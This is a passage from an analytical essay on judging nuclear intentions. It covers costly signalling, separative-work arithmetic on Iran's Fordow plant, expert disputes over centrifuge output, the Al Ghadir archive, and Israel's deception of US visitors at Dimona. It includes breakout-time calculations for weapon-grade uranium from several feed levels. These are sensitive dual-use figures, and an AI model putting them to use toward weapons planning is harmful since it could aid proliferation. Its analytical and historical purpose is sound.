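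Now suppose the hawk believes that 80 per cent of hostile states would sign too, perhaps intending to cheat. The hawk's estimate then falls only to 78 per cent, while the dove's still falls to 8, and the gap grows to 70 points. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same event, but they disagree about how likely hostile states are to sign, and they can't resolve that from the signature. Two officials looking at a tunnel can likewise disagree about how many fuel producers would have dug one.

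Quek notes that the wider evidence on costly signals is mixed and that policymakers who send them rarely cite the logic of sinking costs.

### The rationalist reply

Defenders of costly signalling can reply that vivid events are often informative. The invasion of Czechoslovakia upset Chamberlain, but it was also the first time Germany had used such methods to rule people who were not German. The invasion of Afghanistan was the first direct use of Soviet force outside the Warsaw Pact to restore a friendly government. An unemotional observer might have changed their mind at the same times. Yarhi-Milo accepts that cost and vividness sometimes worked together, and she does not dismiss costly signalling entirely.

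Personal meetings may carry information too. Jervis thought that observers would study behaviour a rival can't fully control, such as facial expressions, for the same reason they look for other indices. This method led Reagan to trust Gorbachev, but it also led Chamberlain to trust Hitler, so it can go badly wrong. But Yarhi-Milo chose not to assess whether her subjects judged their rivals correctly, so her study can't show that leaders would have done better by counting missiles.

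Even a stubborn refusal to be reassured can be rational. Yoder points out that a rising state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while others can still constrain it, and may behave differently once it is stronger. The American agencies reasoned in much the same way about Gorbachev, expecting economic recovery to pay for a later military build-up. Their slowness to change their minds doesn't by itself prove that they reasoned badly.

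The different habits of leaders and agencies also have a less psychological explanation. In *Informing the Leader*, a study of 5,400 texts from American crises during the Cold War, Schub argues that leaders short of time delegate the collection of information to specialised advisers. Some advisers concentrate on a rival's politics, which are hard to assess, and others on its forces, which are easier. An adviser's post therefore affects both what they report and how certain they sound. On this account, a defence adviser could describe the depth of a tunnel with confidence, while a diplomat could offer only a tentative view of its purpose. A leader who wanted to know the purpose would have reason to look beyond the defence adviser's report, however precise.

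Some advisers to intelligence services want them to rely more on costs. JISS, an Israeli security think tank, recommends giving the most weight to behaviour that is hard to reverse, including purchases planned years ahead and lasting changes in military posture. Analysts should then check whether independent indicators agree, and only afterwards consider speeches and diplomatic displays. A buried plant would rank high on this list because it takes years to build and is hard to undo. But the ranking measures commitment, and a country that makes only reactor fuel may be committed to burying its plant because it fears an attack.

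The exposure of a secret site is especially hard to interpret because it is both vivid and informative. People hearing about the site for the first time learn that it exists and that its owner hid it. Hiding a plant is better evidence of a weapons purpose than burying one, so they should become more suspicious even if the announcement has no emotional effect on them. Their increased suspicion is therefore weak evidence for the selective attention thesis.

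People who already knew about the site would provide a better test, since an announcement tells them almost nothing new. The CIA became confident about Fordow when Iran began installing equipment there, before the three leaders announced the site. That fits the rationalist view, but also Yarhi-Milo's, because she expects intelligence agencies to judge by equipment. Testing her claim about leaders would require private records of what Obama, Sarkozy and Brown thought Iran wanted before they learned of the plant, after their briefings and after the announcement.

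## Was Fordow too small for anything but bombs?

Obama's claim that Fordow's size was inconsistent with a peaceful programme can be tested by comparing how much enrichment work 3,000 centrifuges can do in a year with how much is needed to make a reactor's fuel. Judging burial and secrecy takes more guesswork, because an observer has to estimate how many fuel producers would also have buried their plants and kept them secret.

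### The work in a bomb and in a year's fuel

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). A plant splits its uranium feed into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. Let *F*, *P* and *W* be the kilograms of feed, product and waste, and let *x*<sub>f</sub>, *x*<sub>p</sub> and *x*<sub>w</sub> be the share of uranium-235 in each. Then

SWU = *P* · *V*(*x*<sub>p</sub>) + *W* · *V*(*x*<sub>w</sub>) − *F* · *V*(*x*<sub>f</sub>)

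where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

*V* is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction, so stripping the waste counts as work too. No uranium disappears, which fixes the amount of feed:

*F* / *P* = (*x*<sub>p</sub> − *x*<sub>w</sub>) / (*x*<sub>f</sub> − *x*<sub>w</sub>)

To make one kilogram of weapon-grade uranium at 90 per cent from natural uranium at 0.711 per cent, with 0.3 per cent left in the waste, a plant needs 0.897 / 0.00411 = 218.2 kg of feed and discards 217.2 kg. The values of *V* are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. The work is therefore 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869, or about 193 SWU.

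The IAEA's measure for one bomb, which it calls a "significant quantity", is 25 kg of uranium-235. That amount is contained in 27.8 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU) to produce. If each of Fordow's 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges, Iran's first-generation type, produced 0.8 SWU a year, the plant would produce 2,400 SWU a year and take two and a quarter years to make enough for one bomb.

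Starting from reactor-grade uranium is much quicker. If the feed is enriched to 3.5 per cent and the waste is stripped only to the level of natural uranium, a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes 54 SWU, and enough for a bomb takes about 1,500. Fordow could do that in seven to eight months, using about 890 kg of reactor-grade uranium. Iran had made roughly 1,190 kg at Natanz by the end of October 2009, based on the production figures in the IAEA's November report.

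A power reactor needs far more enrichment work because it uses tonnes of uranium. Arms Control Wonk (2006) used a planned Iranian output of 30,000 kg of 3.5 per cent uranium a year, at 3.64 SWU per kilogram. That requires about 109,000 SWU, so Fordow would take 45 years to make one year's supply.

The least certain input is the output of each machine, so the table varies it.

| SWU per machine per year | Whole plant | One year's reactor fuel | One bomb from natural uranium | One bomb from 3.5% uranium |
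|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 1,320 | 83 years | 4.1 years | 14 months |
| 0.8 | 2,400 | 45 years | 2.25 years | 7.5 months |
| 1.5 | 4,500 | 24 years | 14 months | 4 months |
| 3.0 | 9,000 | 12 years | 7 months | 2 months |

The work needed for a bomb also depends on how much uranium-235 is left in the waste and how much uranium the weapon requires. Leaving 0.5 per cent in the waste instead of 0.3 reduces the work from 5,400 to 4,300 SWU, but uses nearly twice as much natural uranium. If the waste stays at 0.3 per cent, a bomb that needs only 16 kg of weapon-grade uranium takes about 3,100 SWU. With both changes, Fordow could make enough for one bomb in about a year at 0.8 SWU per machine.

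At the White House briefing in September 2009, an official said Fordow was the right size for "a bomb or two a year". Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) assumed 16 kg per bomb and an output of about 0.5 SWU per machine, which was Natanz's rate at the time. It found that Fordow would need two years for one bomb and ten years for an arsenal of five. Making two bombs a year from natural uranium would have required four times that output per machine.

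### What the size rules out

Fordow was too small to fuel a power reactor with any plausible centrifuge. To produce one year's reactor fuel in a year, each machine would have had to deliver 36 SWU a year, twelve times the IR-1's theoretical maximum. The more advanced centrifuges Iran was testing, which Iran Watch estimated at about 4 SWU a year, would still have needed nine years.

But a large plant isn't evidence of peaceful intent. Enriching a year's fuel for a reactor takes about twenty times as much work as enriching natural uranium for one bomb, whatever machines a state uses. Any plant big enough to fuel a reactor is therefore big enough for a bomb programme, and a state that wanted a civilian explanation for its bomb-making capacity would have good reason to build a large one. A small plant looks worse because its owner can't give that explanation.

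But a small plant can have civilian uses. The U.S. government acknowledged in its prepared answers that Iran could use Fordow for centrifuge research. Iran called Fordow a pilot plant, which is hard to believe. The Arms Control Association pointed out that Iran already had a pilot plant at Natanz, with room for about 1,000 centrifuges, and did not seem to be equipping Fordow to test single centrifuges and ten-centrifuge cascades, as it did at Natanz.

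Fordow's size fits Iran's other explanation, that the plant was a backup, better than critics allowed. Natanz had only 3,936 centrifuges enriching uranium in November 2009, so Fordow's 3,000 could have replaced about three-quarters of them, though 3,000 was few compared with the 50,000 planned for Natanz. At its 2009 rate, Natanz itself would have needed more than fifty years to make one year's reactor fuel. Unlike Natanz, however, Fordow had very little room to expand because it was inside a tunnel.

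### Too small for bombs as well?

Barzashka and Oelrich, then at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), argued in November 2009 that Fordow suited neither a commercial nor a military programme. They calculated that each IR-1 centrifuge at Natanz averaged 0.44 separative work units (SWU) a year, while most analysts used a figure of about 2. They wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that, at the lower rate, Fordow would need close to a century to enrich enough uranium to run a large reactor for a year, and more than 3.4 years to enrich enough for one bomb, starting from natural uranium. They thought this was far too slow for making a bomb, even if the plant stayed secret.

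The figure of 0.44 separative work units (SWU) a year per centrifuge was calculated from data in a footnote to the IAEA's report. Between 18 November 2008 and 30 October 2009, calibrated instruments at Natanz recorded 814 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride and 9,080 kg of waste uranium hexafluoride. For the uranium-235 in the product and waste to add up to the amount fed in, the waste must have contained about 0.46 per cent uranium-235. The separative work formula then gives roughly 1,900 SWU a year, which is 0.44 for each of about 4,300 working centrifuges.

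David Albright and Paul Brannan of ISIS, the think tank that had identified Natanz, objected within a week. Their *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article on the Fordow Enrichment Plant* (2009) put the average at 0.6 to 0.7 SWU, which they called "undoubtedly too low", and they expected 1.0 to 1.5 from new machines at Fordow. If the waste still contained 0.5 per cent uranium-235, even the lower range would give 12 to 14 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, almost enough for a crude bomb.

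Part of the gap arose because ISIS used Iran's logbooks, which recorded 924 kg of product for a period when calibrated instruments measured 814 kg. ISIS also argued that many of the machines Iran reported as enriching were broken or idle, so dividing output by all of them made the working ones look worse than they were. Barzashka and Oelrich (2009), in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis*, replied that this would matter much only if half or more of the reported machines were idle, and asked whether Iran waited for inspectors to arrive before switching on its centrifuges.

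A forecast of Fordow's output should use an average per centrifuge that includes the broken ones. A plant with 3,000 centrifuges, a third of them broken, produces only as much as the 2,000 working ones, and ISIS gave little reason to think that Iran's centrifuges would break less often under a mountain.

A second exchange was partly a misunderstanding. In *Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow*, Albright and Brannan (2009) calculated that machines producing 0.44 SWU would have made only 532 kg of enriched hexafluoride a year at Natanz, where the logbooks showed about 996 kg. But they assumed the waste contained 0.25 per cent uranium-235, a figure Barzashka and Oelrich had used for hypothetical examples, not for Natanz. With 0.4 per cent, the prediction rises to 704 kg. Barzashka and Oelrich said that using their waste figure, the right number of machines and the calibrated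 data closed the rest of the gap.

Albright and Brannan had a better point about the bomb estimate. Barzashka and Oelrich had assumed 0.25 per cent uranium-235 in the waste there too, which overstated how long a bomb would take a state with uranium to spare. At 0.44 SWU per machine, leaving 0.25 per cent in the waste gives 4.4 years per bomb. Leaving 0.46 per cent gives about 3.4 years, which matches the figure they published in 2010.

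They also disagreed about how much uranium a bomb needs. Barzashka, in *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, defended using the IAEA's full significant quantity, arguing that a bomb with less uranium needs a more sophisticated design. Iran would then spend the time it saved on enrichment developing that design, and probably conducting a nuclear test that everyone would notice.

By February 2010 the rival estimates overlapped. Arms Control Wonk's *Consensus Emerges on Iran's Centrifuges* (2010) listed ISIS at 0.5 to 1.0 SWU and the FAS analysts at 0.44 to 0.88, though the FAS analysts thought their upper figure highly unlikely. Later measurements partly supported both sides. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, found 0.49 to 0.64 between February and October 2009, slightly below what ISIS had called too low at the time. The average then rose to about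 0.9 in 2010 and fell back to 0.74 by August 2011. Those figures leave out perhaps a tenth of the work, which ended up in tanks of discarded gas.

Barzashka and Oelrich were nearly right about Natanz in 2009, but its performance that year was a poor guide to the next two. Barzashka found in an update that the machines were performing 60 per cent better than a year earlier, according to Eurasia Review's *Report Shows Iran Improved Uranium Enrichment In 2010*. Disagreement over the machines' capacity continued. According to the Washington Institute, American officials assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU per machine when they estimated how fast Iran could break out, while Iran used 0.66.

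### Slow, or one part of something larger

At the 2010 rate of 0.9 SWU per centrifuge per year, Fordow would have needed two years to turn natural uranium into what the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. Whether that is too slow depends on how Iran would have used the plant. Barzashka and Oelrich argued that speed matters most in a breakout, so Iran would do better to expel the inspectors and use the larger capacity at Natanz. Albright and Brannan answered that other states would detect a breakout wherever it happened and would probably destroy Natanz, while a plant inside a mountain might survive. Taking two years would matter less in a sneak-out, as long as nobody found the plant.

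Inferring Fordow's purpose from measured output has a more basic problem. Several governments dated the plant's design work to 2006, but Natanz did not begin operating until February 2007, so the designers may not have had the centrifuge results that Barzashka argued Tehran planned around. In 2006, Arms Control Wonk calculated from Iran's own planning figures that each machine should produce 2.3 SWU a year. Designers who believed that number would have expected 6,900 SWU a year from 3,000 machines, enough for a bomb from natural uranium in about nine months. Fordow could therefore have been planned at the right size for a bomb programme and turned out too small because its machines produced less than expected.

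Barzashka and Oelrich thought Fordow made most sense as one of several similar plants. In FAS's *Figuring Out Fordow*, Oelrich called it quite plausible that Iran had planned a network of covert plants and that Fordow was the one other governments had found. When Iran announced ten more enrichment plants a few days later, he wrote that it was getting harder to give Iran the benefit of the doubt.

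A network of such plants would strengthen the military explanation much more than the civilian one. Ten Fordows at 0.44 SWU per machine would produce 13,200 SWU a year. That is enough to enrich natural uranium for more than two bombs a year, but enriching one year's fuel for a reactor would still take about eight years.

### The Al Ghadir documents

In early 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. The documents concern the Amad Plan, Iran's programme of the early 2000s to build five nuclear warheads for missiles. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019) concluded from them that Fordow had begun as Al Ghadir, an Amad project to make weapon-grade uranium. Pabian, a career specialist in satellite imagery, matched a photograph of the project's support buildings, and drawings of its tunnels, to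 the site near Qom.

A schedule from about 2002 shows work on the enrichment plant starting in September 2001 and finishing in March 2004. In the first half of 2002, the planners recorded the work as 0 per cent complete, against a target of 10 per cent. The schedule fits the satellite images of digging at Fordow between 2002 and 2004, which ISIS (2009) could not tie to an enrichment plant. It contradicts Iran's statement that work on the nuclear plant began only in 2007.

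The document that bears most directly on the plant's purpose is a draft order, which Israeli officials dated to about 2001. It makes the defence ministry, instead of the atomic agency, responsible for enriching uranium from 3 per cent to over 90 per cent. The agency was to supply the 3 per cent uranium, though the order doesn't give its source. Albright and colleagues infer that the ministry would have done the enrichment at Al Ghadir. They report that another document puts the plant's expected output at enough for at least one or two bombs a year.

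That output agrees with the arithmetic. One of several early floor plans shows 18 cascades, which Albright and colleagues estimate at 168 machines each, or 3,024 machines. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb from 3 per cent feed takes about 1,650 SWU, so at 0.8 SWU per machine a year the plant could make about one and a half bombs' worth annually. The floor plan also seems to divide the cascades into groups of twelve, four and two. That would suit a plant that raises uranium to weapon grade in steps, because each later step has less material to process and needs fewer machines. Pakistan's enrichment programme used a similar arrangement.

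Barzashka and Oelrich were therefore right that Fordow made little sense alone. The planners apparently intended it to finish enriching uranium that another plant had partly enriched, which is why 3,000 centrifuges were enough.

Some caution about the archive is reasonable because it reached the public through a government that wanted the world to distrust Iran. Albright also relied on Israeli officials for some dates and for handwritten material. The draft order was undated, and the floor plans were early studies. Iranian officials dismissed the archive when Israel unveiled it, and Albright and colleagues report that Iran still denies having designed the plant for anything but low-enriched uranium. But the tunnel drawings match entrances photographed by satellite, and a forger would have struggled to invent a separate set of schedules and floor plans that agreed with the drawings. The documents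 are strong evidence that Iran originally designed Fordow to make bomb material.

The drawings also include traps to stop a blast at the tunnel entrances from travelling inside, so the designers were expecting air attack before anyone had exposed Natanz. Fordow reflected both fear of attack and a weapons purpose, but an observer could not have inferred the weapons purpose from the burial alone.

### Designed for bombs, but had Iran decided to build them?

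The archive contains nothing about the plant after 2003, when Iran reorganised and reduced the Amad Plan. The case that Fordow was still a bomb plant between then and its exposure in 2009 rests mainly on what inspectors saw that October. According to Albright, Pabian and Stricker's *Summary of Report*, one of the two centrifuge halls had piping suited to low-enriched uranium. In the other, workers were tearing out the piping and cutting rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the cascades.

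Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger heating vessels for the feed. Some inspectors suspected that it was removing evidence by hastily turning a weapons hall into a fuel hall. A fuel plant needs large containers, but a hall that takes in highly enriched uranium uses small ones, because too much of the material in one place can start a chain reaction.

The IAEA's formal report the following month contained none of this. The plant did match Iran's declared design, but Iran had submitted that design on 18 October, more than three weeks after the exposure, so the match does not show what Iran had planned in the summer. Several governments had also given the agency design information, and its accuracy is better evidence against a hasty conversion. If they had described the plant as it stood before the exposure, and in enough detail, a recent switch from weapons to fuel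 should have produced a mismatch. Albright and colleagues find the inspectors' view the most convincing, but acknowledge that some evidence contradicts it.

Even if Fordow was still arranged to make weapon-grade uranium, that would not prove Iran had decided to build a bomb. The plant's designers had counted on getting uranium enriched to 3 per cent from elsewhere, perhaps Natanz. By 2009 inspectors were watching Natanz, so Iran had no known supply it could use in secret.

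American intelligence agencies drew the same distinction, apparently without knowing about Al Ghadir. In September 2009 they judged that Fordow could produce about one weapon's worth of uranium a year "if they chose to do so". The U.S. government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* said only that the plant "may be well-suited for a military purpose", and admitted that Washington did not know which centrifuges Iran would install.

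The agencies were even more tentative in their annual threat assessment of February 2010, which Arms Control Wonk's *IC Threat Report on Iran* (2010) quotes. They found it unclear whether Iran had any motive beyond preserving its enrichment know-how if attacked. They added that the plant's small size and its protection under a mountain would "fit nicely with a strategy of keeping the option open". Joshua Pollack, who wrote the post, noticed that the agencies had dropped Obama's claim about the plant's configuration and said only that Iran could configure it for highly enriched uranium. A few weeks earlier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had said there was no sign that Iran's government had decided to pursue a weapons programme.

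The archive does not refute the agencies' 2009 judgment that Iran had not decided to make a bomb, because its papers stop in 2003. *The Iran Nuclear Archive*, a separate study by Harvard's Belfer Center, lists how Iran's intentions changed between 2003 and 2019 as one of the questions the documents leave unanswered. The agencies probably underestimated how specifically Iran had designed Fordow for bombs, but their judgment about its decision may still have been right.

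### From 5 per cent to 60

Iran exceeded the 5 per cent enrichment limit it had declared for Fordow in 2009. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's history, *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)*, Iran told the IAEA in June 2011 that it would enrich to 20 per cent there, and began in December. It had a civilian reason, since a research reactor in Tehran used 20 per cent fuel and needed far less fuel than a power station. But Albright and Walrond judged in autumn 2011 that Iran already had more than enough for that reactor.

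Fordow's size mattered less when the feed was uranium already enriched to 20 per cent. Enriching enough of that feed further for one bomb takes about 290 separative work units (SWU), if the waste is left at 3.5 per cent. A plant producing 2,400 SWU a year could do that in about six weeks, not counting the time needed to rearrange the piping.

Under an interim agreement of November 2013, Iran stopped enriching above 5 per cent at Fordow. In the 2015 nuclear deal it agreed to stop all enrichment there for fifteen years, keep only 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges in one wing and turn the plant into a research centre. A government set on building a bomb soon would hardly have accepted these terms, but one that wanted to keep the option might have, because the tunnel and some of the centrifuges stayed in place.

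The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019, reached 20 per cent again in January 2021 and began producing 60 per cent uranium there in November 2022, days after the IAEA's board censured it. That timing suggests Iran was partly using enrichment to put pressure on other governments. But no power reactor needs 60 per cent fuel, and uranium at that level takes very little further enrichment to reach weapon grade.

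Early in 2023 inspectors on an unannounced visit found that Iran had made an undeclared change to the plant's set-up for making highly enriched uranium. They also found particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, close to weapon grade. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation, and the IAEA later said the information it had received was not inconsistent with that explanation. A few particles show that the cascades could reach that level, at least briefly. But they are weak evidence of an order to produce weapon-grade uranium, because such an order would have left kilograms of the material.

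Fordow was running six cascades of IR-1 centrifuges and seven of the much more powerful IR-6 by May 2025, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*. The physicist Rob Goldston calculated that enriching Iran's whole stock of 60 per cent uranium to 90 per cent would take 564 separative work units (SWU), about 1 per cent of the work already put into it. Even the plant that Iran declared in 2009, at 0.8 SWU per machine a year, could have enriched the whole stock in less than three months and enough for one bomb in under ten days. Yet in March 2025, three months before the United States bombed Fordow, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that American agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

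## Does hiding a site say more than hardening it? Dimona and Kumchang-ri

Fordow was both buried and secret, so it can't show which is better evidence of a weapons purpose. Two older cases help to separate burial from secrecy. From 1958 Israel built a reactor above ground near the desert town of Dimona and misled American diplomats about what it was. In 1960 American analysts correctly concluded that Israel wanted plutonium for bombs. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was hiding a nuclear plant in tunnels at Kumchang-ri, but experts who visited found the tunnels empty.

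### A reactor in plain view

Israel pursued a plutonium bomb. A reactor running on natural uranium turns some of the uranium into plutonium, which a reprocessing or separation plant then chemically extracts from the used fuel. A reactor can also produce electricity or serve research, so the separation plant is better evidence of what the owner wants.

Much of what outsiders know about the American side of the story comes from declassified documents collected by Avner Cohen, a historian of Israel's nuclear programme, and William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) traces the project to a secret study that Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion ordered in 1955. The following year Israel asked the United States for a 10-megawatt reactor. Such a reactor could make plutonium, so American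 officials insisted on strict safeguards, and Israel dropped the request. In October 1957 Shimon Peres, the senior official at Israel's defence ministry, signed a secret agreement with France for a large reactor comparable to the one at Marcoule, where France made its own plutonium. Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium, on condition that Israel used it peacefully.

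Israel also accepted a 1-megawatt American research reactor at Soreq and started it up at a public ceremony in June 1960. Cohen and Burr think Israel's planners wanted the small reactor partly as camouflage for the large one at Dimona.

Israel concealed the purpose of the construction at Dimona but hardly hid the site, which anyone on the road could see. JTA's *Construction Work on Israel's New Atomic Reactor is Kept No Secret* (1960), a news agency report that ridiculed the American charge of deception, described buses full of building workers leaving Beersheba for the site each morning.

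Israeli officials gave Americans several false explanations of the site. In September 1960 the American ambassador, Ogden Reid, flew near it in a helicopter with Addy Cohen, a Treasury official. When asked about the construction below, Cohen said it was a textile plant. In 2015 he told historians that he had made this up on the spot, and that there really was a textile plant near Dimona. But in December 1960 he had told American diplomats "that was our story at the time", which makes it sound less like his own improvisation. Other officials described the site as a centre for metallurgical research, a weather station or part of a new university. The director general of the development ministry came closest to the truth when he called it a military installation and suggested asking the military attaché.

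Israel broke no reporting rule by keeping Dimona secret, whereas the IAEA found that Iran had broken one at Fordow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not yet exist, and Israel had not agreed to a ban on concealment like the one later included in SALT I. American analysts therefore had to judge the secrecy without a legal breach to cite.

### Almost three years of missed signs

The United States may have photographed Dimona within months of the first digging. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic centre, recalled that U-2 spy planes photographed the excavations in 1958 and that analysts judged the site a "probable" nuclear one. By his account, the centre's director showed the pictures to President Eisenhower and to Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and neither man reacted. This is later testimony, and Cohen and Burr say it still needs support from government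 records.

The written record is clearer about other clues. In December 1960 the US Intelligence Board ordered a post-mortem on why its agencies had taken so long to identify the Dimona reactor. According to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*, the January 1961 report found that some agencies had held information since April 1958 that could have alerted them to Israel's intentions. That April, Ernst David Bergmann, the chairman of Israel's atomic energy commission, told an American diplomat that Israel planned an "experimental" reactor. Analysts assumed he meant Soreq. The State Department then filed the embassy's report under general research instead of nuclear energy, where a specialist would have looked.

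In June 1959 Norwegian officials told a visitor from the Atomic Energy Commission about the sale of heavy water to Israel, but the memo about that conversation did not reach senior officials in Washington until December 1960. Around the same time as the visit, a sensitive intelligence source mentioned the site in the Negev desert. Analysts discounted that source's report because other claims in it were plainly untrue.

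The post-mortem blamed poor information sharing and follow-up, and judged that the agencies could have understood Israel's intentions at least a year earlier. Some people Avner Cohen interviewed in the 1990s, including John Hadden, a former CIA station chief in Tel Aviv, thought officials sympathetic to Israel had held reports back. This testimony, too, came decades later. But the released post-mortem never mentions the U-2, so it probably isn't a complete account either.

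The discovery began with gossip in late July 1960, when an employee of the American company that had installed the Soreq reactor spoke to the embassy. An Israeli oil executive had told him that the French were helping to build a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba. The State Department sent out the CIA's follow-up questions with only routine priority, and a member of the French atomic energy commission flatly denied any collaboration on a power reactor. Meanwhile, American and British military attachés photographed the site, including the reactor's dome.

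In November Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer from the University of Michigan, visited Israel as a guest of its atomic energy commission. He noticed that Israel was training far more nuclear specialists than its declared projects needed. At one institute, somebody embarrassed his guide by mentioning plans to work with gram quantities of plutonium. Gomberg told American officials on 1 December that he thought Israel was building a large secret reactor.

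### What the secrecy added

American analysts could see that the site was nuclear but could not tell from photographs which kind of reactor it held. *Israeli Reactor Site Near Beersheba*, an Atomic Energy Commission report of 9 December 1960, based its answer largely on the possible purpose of one tall cylinder. If it was an exhaust stack, the site probably contained an air-cooled reactor for making plutonium, like the one at Marcoule. If it was a water tank, the reactor might generate electricity as well.

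The commission's analysts listed four possible designs. The smallest, a 15-megawatt research reactor, would produce about 4 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the largest would produce 60 to 90 kilograms. They thought the most likely design was a 100-megawatt heavy-water reactor, which would produce about 30 kilograms a year. American officials estimated a few years later that 6 to 12 kilograms would supply up to two test devices, so 30 kilograms might be enough for about five.

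The power lines, the dome and the whole site at Dimona were too big for a research reactor, which counted against the claim that Israel was building only that. But the most likely design could provide both electricity and material for bombs, so the physical evidence could not show which Israel wanted. The analysts relied on the secrecy to answer that question, and said it suggested that Israel intended to make weapon-grade plutonium.

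The CIA and other agencies had reached the same view the day before, in a special estimate. They accepted that the site could be interpreted in several ways but believed that "plutonium production for weapons is at least one major purpose of this effort". They treated the secrecy and the remote location as strong evidence. They expected Israel to have some weapon-grade plutonium by 1963 or 1964, which was two or three years too early. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, a British assessment of September 1961 also found reason to suppose that the programme's purpose was partly military.

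Israel's secrecy about Dimona was informative because Israel did not hide all its nuclear work. It had opened the Soreq reactor with a ceremony six months earlier, and could have announced a second peaceful reactor the same way. Lying risked its good relations with Washington and possibly its American aid. To use invented numbers, suppose an analyst starts at even odds that a reactor is for weapons, and thinks 90 per cent of states building one for bombs would lie about it but only 10 per cent of those building one for peaceful use would. Learning that the owner lied then raises the probability of a weapons purpose from 50 to 90 per cent. Burial is weaker evidence, because a state that fears attack might bury a lawful plant but would be unlikely to call it a textile factory.

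Ben-Gurion gave Reid an innocent reason for the secrecy. He said Arab states would boycott the foreign companies working on the reactor if their names came out. The boycott was real, and it would explain why Israel withheld its suppliers' names. But Israel could have admitted to a research reactor without naming them, so the boycott doesn't explain why it called the site a textile plant.

Analysts learned much less from Dimona's cost, although expensive acts are supposed to be more informative. On 8 December the secretary of state, Christian Herter, put the reactor's cost at $40 million to $80 million. Eleven days later Eisenhower spoke of $100 million to $200 million. A government can't infer much from what a rival was willing to pay if its own estimates of the price differ so widely.

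### Deceived by a friend

Herter summoned the Israeli ambassador on 9 December and showed him photographs of the reactor. In private, CIA Director Allen Dulles complained that Israel had "by no means come clean with us", and G. Lewis Jones, the assistant secretary of state for the region, wrote of a widespread impression that "the Israelis have inexcusably duped us".

Yet Jones spent the same weeks trying to calm the other agencies and keep anyone from cutting off aid to Israel. On 21 December Ben-Gurion told Israel's parliament that the reactor was exclusively for peaceful purposes. Few in Washington believed him, but the State Department publicly welcomed the assurance. Eisenhower wanted Israel to accept IAEA inspections and told officials to pursue this quietly. In January Ben-Gurion said that Israel would not accept them "until all reactors are treated as equals".

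American officials concluded that Israel was probably building a bomb and had lied to them, but they still treated it as a friend, partly because earlier relations had been good. Cohen and Burr also mention Israel's support within the United States and Eisenhower having only weeks left in office, though the documents don't show how much each reason mattered. Kennedy, who had more time, pressed Israel much harder, but he too was trying to restrain a friendly state. In 1969 Richard Nixon accepted Israel's nuclear status as long as Israel kept it secret.

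Egypt had much more to fear from the same reactor. Its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, declared that an Israeli nuclear weapons programme would mean war. In 1964 President Johnson wanted to tell Nasser that American visitors had found Dimona peaceful, because the US embassy in Cairo thought Nasser might otherwise launch a pre-emptive strike. Israel's prime minister, Levi Eshkol, resisted this for months. He thought Nasser was less likely to attack if he had to worry about what was at Dimona, according to a National Security Archive collection reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020).

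An observer who correctly infers that a site is for weapons therefore still has to work out whom the weapons threaten. The United States' answer depended on its existing beliefs about Israel, and neither the concrete nor the cover story indicated whom the weapons threatened.

### The plant that American visitors missed

Dimona's most incriminating part was underground. Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, describe it as a six-storey separation plant that few people knew about, even on the French and Israeli sides. Burial both protected the plant and hid it. No American observer saw the plant, so none could read its burial as a sign of anything.

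Most of what is known about Dimona's plutonium separation plant comes from testimony in 1986. Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked at Dimona, described the plant to the Sunday Times. Francis Perrin, France's high commissioner for atomic energy from 1951 to 1970, then confirmed that the designers had intended the whole complex for weapons from the start. The French company Saint-Gobain supplied the separation plant under a separate contract. French sources said it was finished around 1965, and Israel reportedly began producing plutonium the next year.

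American scientists visited Dimona while this was going on. Cohen and Burr now count eight visits between 1961 and 1969, though the 2020 collection refers to nine teams. Before each visit, staff at Dimona spent weeks disguising parts of the site. The director, Manes Pratt, told the first team that the reactor would give Israel experience in preparation for nuclear power. He told the 1965 team that used fuel would probably go back to France, but Israel never returned any and reprocessed the fuel itself.

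Israel also limited what the visitors could do. For the 1965 visit, the United States asked for at least two days, full access to operating records and permission to make independent measurements. Eshkol refused, saying the Americans were guests and not inspectors. The team got about ten and a half hours on a Saturday. The Atomic Energy Commission (1965) acknowledged to Congress that its experts could not see all the facilities in one day, but they thought they had seen enough to judge the site. They found nothing that suggested an early weapons programme.

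By 1966 the visitors were admitting a "bare possibility" that Israel had made about 3 kilograms of plutonium since the previous visit. In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence bureau received reports from Tel Aviv that Israel had finished, or would soon finish, a separation plant at Dimona. Six weeks later another team wrote that no such plant existed or was being built there. Shortly before the war that June, Israel secretly assembled two or three nuclear devices, according to a participant's account published in 2017.

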